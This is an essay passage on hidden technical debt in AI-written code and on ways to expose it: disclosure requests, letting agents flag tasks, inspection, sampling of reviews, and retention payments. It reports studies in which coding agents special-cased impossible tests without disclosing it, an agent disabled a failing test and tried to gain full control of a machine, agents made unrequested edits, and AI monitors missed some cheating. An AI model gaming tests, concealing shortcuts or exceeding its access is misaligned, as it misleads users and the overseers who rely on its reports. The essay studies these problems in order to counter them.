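Asking for a list of what is unfinished turns hidden debt into declared debt, at least when the author knows about it. Ghosh tested this on programming problems in which a visible test required a wrong answer. After the agents finished, Ghosh asked them to report what they had changed, why, and anything the user should know. In all 55 reports on solutions where they had cheated with a special case, the agents disclosed it. Without that request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had mentioned it in none of their 52 cases.

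Asking one extra question takes very little effort, and the effect is large. But the tasks were single functions with one obvious shortcut, and the wording encouraged disclosure. On a long project, an agent may have forgotten a shortcut or never recognised it as one. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in business software, almost always reported success and was unaware of its mistakes. A list can't include rework that nobody has discovered, and people may also leave things off if their managers punish them for admitting problems.

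Agents can also be given a way to stop before they take the shortcut. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the option to flag a task for a human sharply reduced cheating by OpenAI's models and caused only a relatively small loss on ordinary tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether agents recognise when to give up by putting obstacles in otherwise solvable tasks. It describes an agent that kept retrying a blocked operation, tried to gain full control of the machine and disabled the failing test. If an agent stops instead, a person has to be available to deal with the problem.

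Declaring debt can mislead whoever works on the code next. Programmers often leave "TODO" comments in code to mark unfinished work. Saccone and Garikapati (2026), in *Agent Distraction*, studied millions of sessions at Google in which agents read such code. About 13% of the sessions contained a TODO or similar comment linked to a bug report. Agents ignored the comment in 94% of encounters. In 83% of the sessions where they acted on it, nobody had asked them to.

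Of these unrequested detours, 41% pursued bug reports that were already closed. Another 57% concerned open bugs outside the requested task, and in 39% of those the agent edited code. Sessions with a detour used 77% more tokens and made developers wait 105% longer than comparable sessions. Saccone and Garikapati controlled for developer, task type and code complexity, among other factors, but harder tasks may still explain some of the difference.

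The average increase in token use across all sessions is much smaller. If each encounter counts as a session, about 0.13 × 0.06 × 0.83 = 0.65% of sessions, or one in 150, had an unrequested detour. If each of those used 77% more tokens, total use rose by about 0.5%. That seems worthwhile for knowing where the debt is, although a single wrong edit could cost far more than the extra tokens.

Deleting notes when the work is done would prevent many of the detours that outdated notes cause. Google used agents to find obsolete TODO comments and check their history, and human reviewers accepted more than 95% of the proposed deletions. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that correcting an outdated instruction prevented all attempts by agents to use the old path, and deleting it prevented most of them. Someone needs to be responsible for keeping a list of unfinished work up to date.

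### Inspection by people who inherit the work

Someone who has to build on a piece of work has a reason to look for problems its author might tolerate. Inspection is also one of the few ways to find poor design that tests miss. Quality prompts can make code tidier, but someone still has to judge whether the design suits the next change, as the maintainers did in METR's study.

Whoever inspects the work needs to look at the code as well as the result. *The Observability Gap* (2026) describes a system in which agents wrote the code for 3D scenes and people judged the scenes by their appearance. Even an accurate judgement of how a scene looked might not reveal what had gone wrong in the code.

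Telling a model that its work will be inspected can change how it does the work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks that had one impossible test. When Ghosh added a sentence saying that a person would review the work, it cheated on six. Telling it not to special-case tests reduced the number to one. The model still solved 28 of 30 ordinary tasks with either sentence, compared with 29 with neither. These notices take almost no effort to add, but they may stop working if models learn that nobody follows up.

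Real inspection takes much more time. One practitioner told Lyu and colleagues that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people were starting to give up reading them. At 300 lines an hour, reading them all would take 33 to 67 hours a week. Others described backlogs of unreviewed changes and complained that the burden had moved from the person who produced the code to the person downstream.

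In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers for most changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time reviewing code, and authors often wait more than a day for comments. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft that found reviews rarely catch deep logical errors, and expects people to do even worse with large amounts of plausible AI-written code. In that case, mandatory review slows work without providing much assurance. Independent agents could check every change, and people would handle the risky or legally sensitive ones.

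The argument about volume is strong, but the evidence that agents can do the job is weaker. Much of it comes from benchmarks that use tests to judge agents' solutions, and solving problems is a different skill from noticing what the tests missed. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on tasks from real projects. Ghosh's AI judge, a current Claude model, caught all 55 special cases, but these were also in short functions.

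Monperrus acknowledges that an agent reviewing code may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote it, and suggests using several different models. That may help, but all of them could still approve a program that meets an incomplete specification, as the database that stored nothing did.

Even when human inspection finds a problem, it provides little protection if the inspector cannot stop the work or at least get the fault recorded. One practitioner interviewed by Lyu and colleagues knew there was a "landmine" in some AI-generated code but carried on because of delivery pressure. Others relying on the gate might not know about that debt.

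Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, so the dispute is mainly about routine ones. But it is hard to tell which changes are routine. A delivery charge looks like an ordinary feature, and a stub that always returns $4 looks like a very simple one. Agents could review every change first, and people could then inspect the riskiest ones and a random sample of the rest. The sample would also show how much the agents miss.

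### How to spend an expert's time

Suppose a project has ten checkpoints and 20 hours of expert time. The expert can do a shallow two-hour review at every checkpoint, or a deep ten-hour review at two chosen at random. The work before each checkpoint adds one serious fault, which stays in the code until somebody catches it. A shallow review catches a given fault 20% of the time, and a deep review 80%.

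If each review covers only the new work, ten shallow reviews with a 20% catch rate find 10 × 0.2 = 2 faults on average, and two deep reviews with an 80% catch rate find 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The shallow reviews find more faults whenever their catch rate is more than a fifth of the deep rate. But if the faults are subtle, such as a special-case branch that looks plausible, the shallow rate might be only 5%, and the deep reviews would find about three times as many.

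The answer also changes if each review covers all the code written so far:

| Assumption | Faults found by ten shallow reviews | Faults found by two deep reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews cover only new work | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Reviews cover only new work, and faults are subtle | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Reviews cover all work so far, and each look is an independent chance | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Reviews cover all work so far, but repeated looks miss the same faults | 2.0 | 5.9 |

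In the last two cases, a deep review at checkpoint eight can find faults from all eight stages. Ten shallow reviews do just as well if each is a fresh chance to notice an old fault, but the repeated looks add nothing if the expert skims the same way every time. The last case is probably closer to reality for one expert working from one checklist, and it favours deep reviews. But it also assumes the expert can read everything in ten hours, which becomes less realistic as the code grows.

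Random selection leaves an 80% chance that the last checkpoint gets no deep review. Reserving one of the two reviews for that checkpoint and choosing the other at random would raise the third row's figure from 6.5 to 8.8. But many of those faults would be found only at the end, when other work may depend on them. A project that needs early warnings might accept finding fewer faults to find them sooner.

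The authors also shouldn't know in advance which checkpoints the expert will choose. If they do, they can put their shortcuts in the others.

### Payment held back until the work has run in use

Construction customers commonly hold back a small percentage of the price, known as retention, and pay part of it only after the building has been in use for a set period. Software customers can do the same. This exposes debt that causes failures in ordinary use, including faults that appear only under conditions the tests did not reproduce. It does not expose untidy code that works, or faults that appear after the period ends.

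Suppose a supplier has a $10 million contract with 5% held back for a year, and a shortcut has a 40% chance of causing a failure that forfeits the $500,000. The expected loss is $200,000, so the retention discourages the shortcut only if the shortcut saves less than that. Holding back 20% would raise the limit to $800,000. But the supplier has to finance the delay, which at 8% interest costs $40,000 if 5% is held back and $160,000 if 20% is. The supplier will probably add this to the price, and a small firm may not be able to wait for the money.

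Like a convertible security, retention makes it less profitable to look good at an early gate. This is a reason to expect less hidden debt, but it doesn't show how much less there is in practice. Retention also creates a new risk for the supplier, because a customer can dispute the quality of sound work to save money.

Under a warranty, the customer instead pays in full, and the supplier promises to repair faults free of charge for a set period. The supplier's cost rises with the number of faults instead of stopping at a fixed sum, so it has more reason to avoid them. But the customer has to enforce the warranty, which is worth little if the supplier goes bankrupt. Both arrangements also need a clear definition of a fault, which IBM and the Queensland government never agreed on.

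Neither arrangement helps much when the customer causes the debt or misreads the failure. Canadian government executives chose to remove functions from Phoenix, and withholding money from IBM would not have changed the executives' incentive to launch on time and within budget. The Post Office blamed subpostmasters for Horizon's false shortfalls. A year of use would have exposed the faults only if someone other than the Post Office and its supplier had been able to determine what caused the shortfalls.
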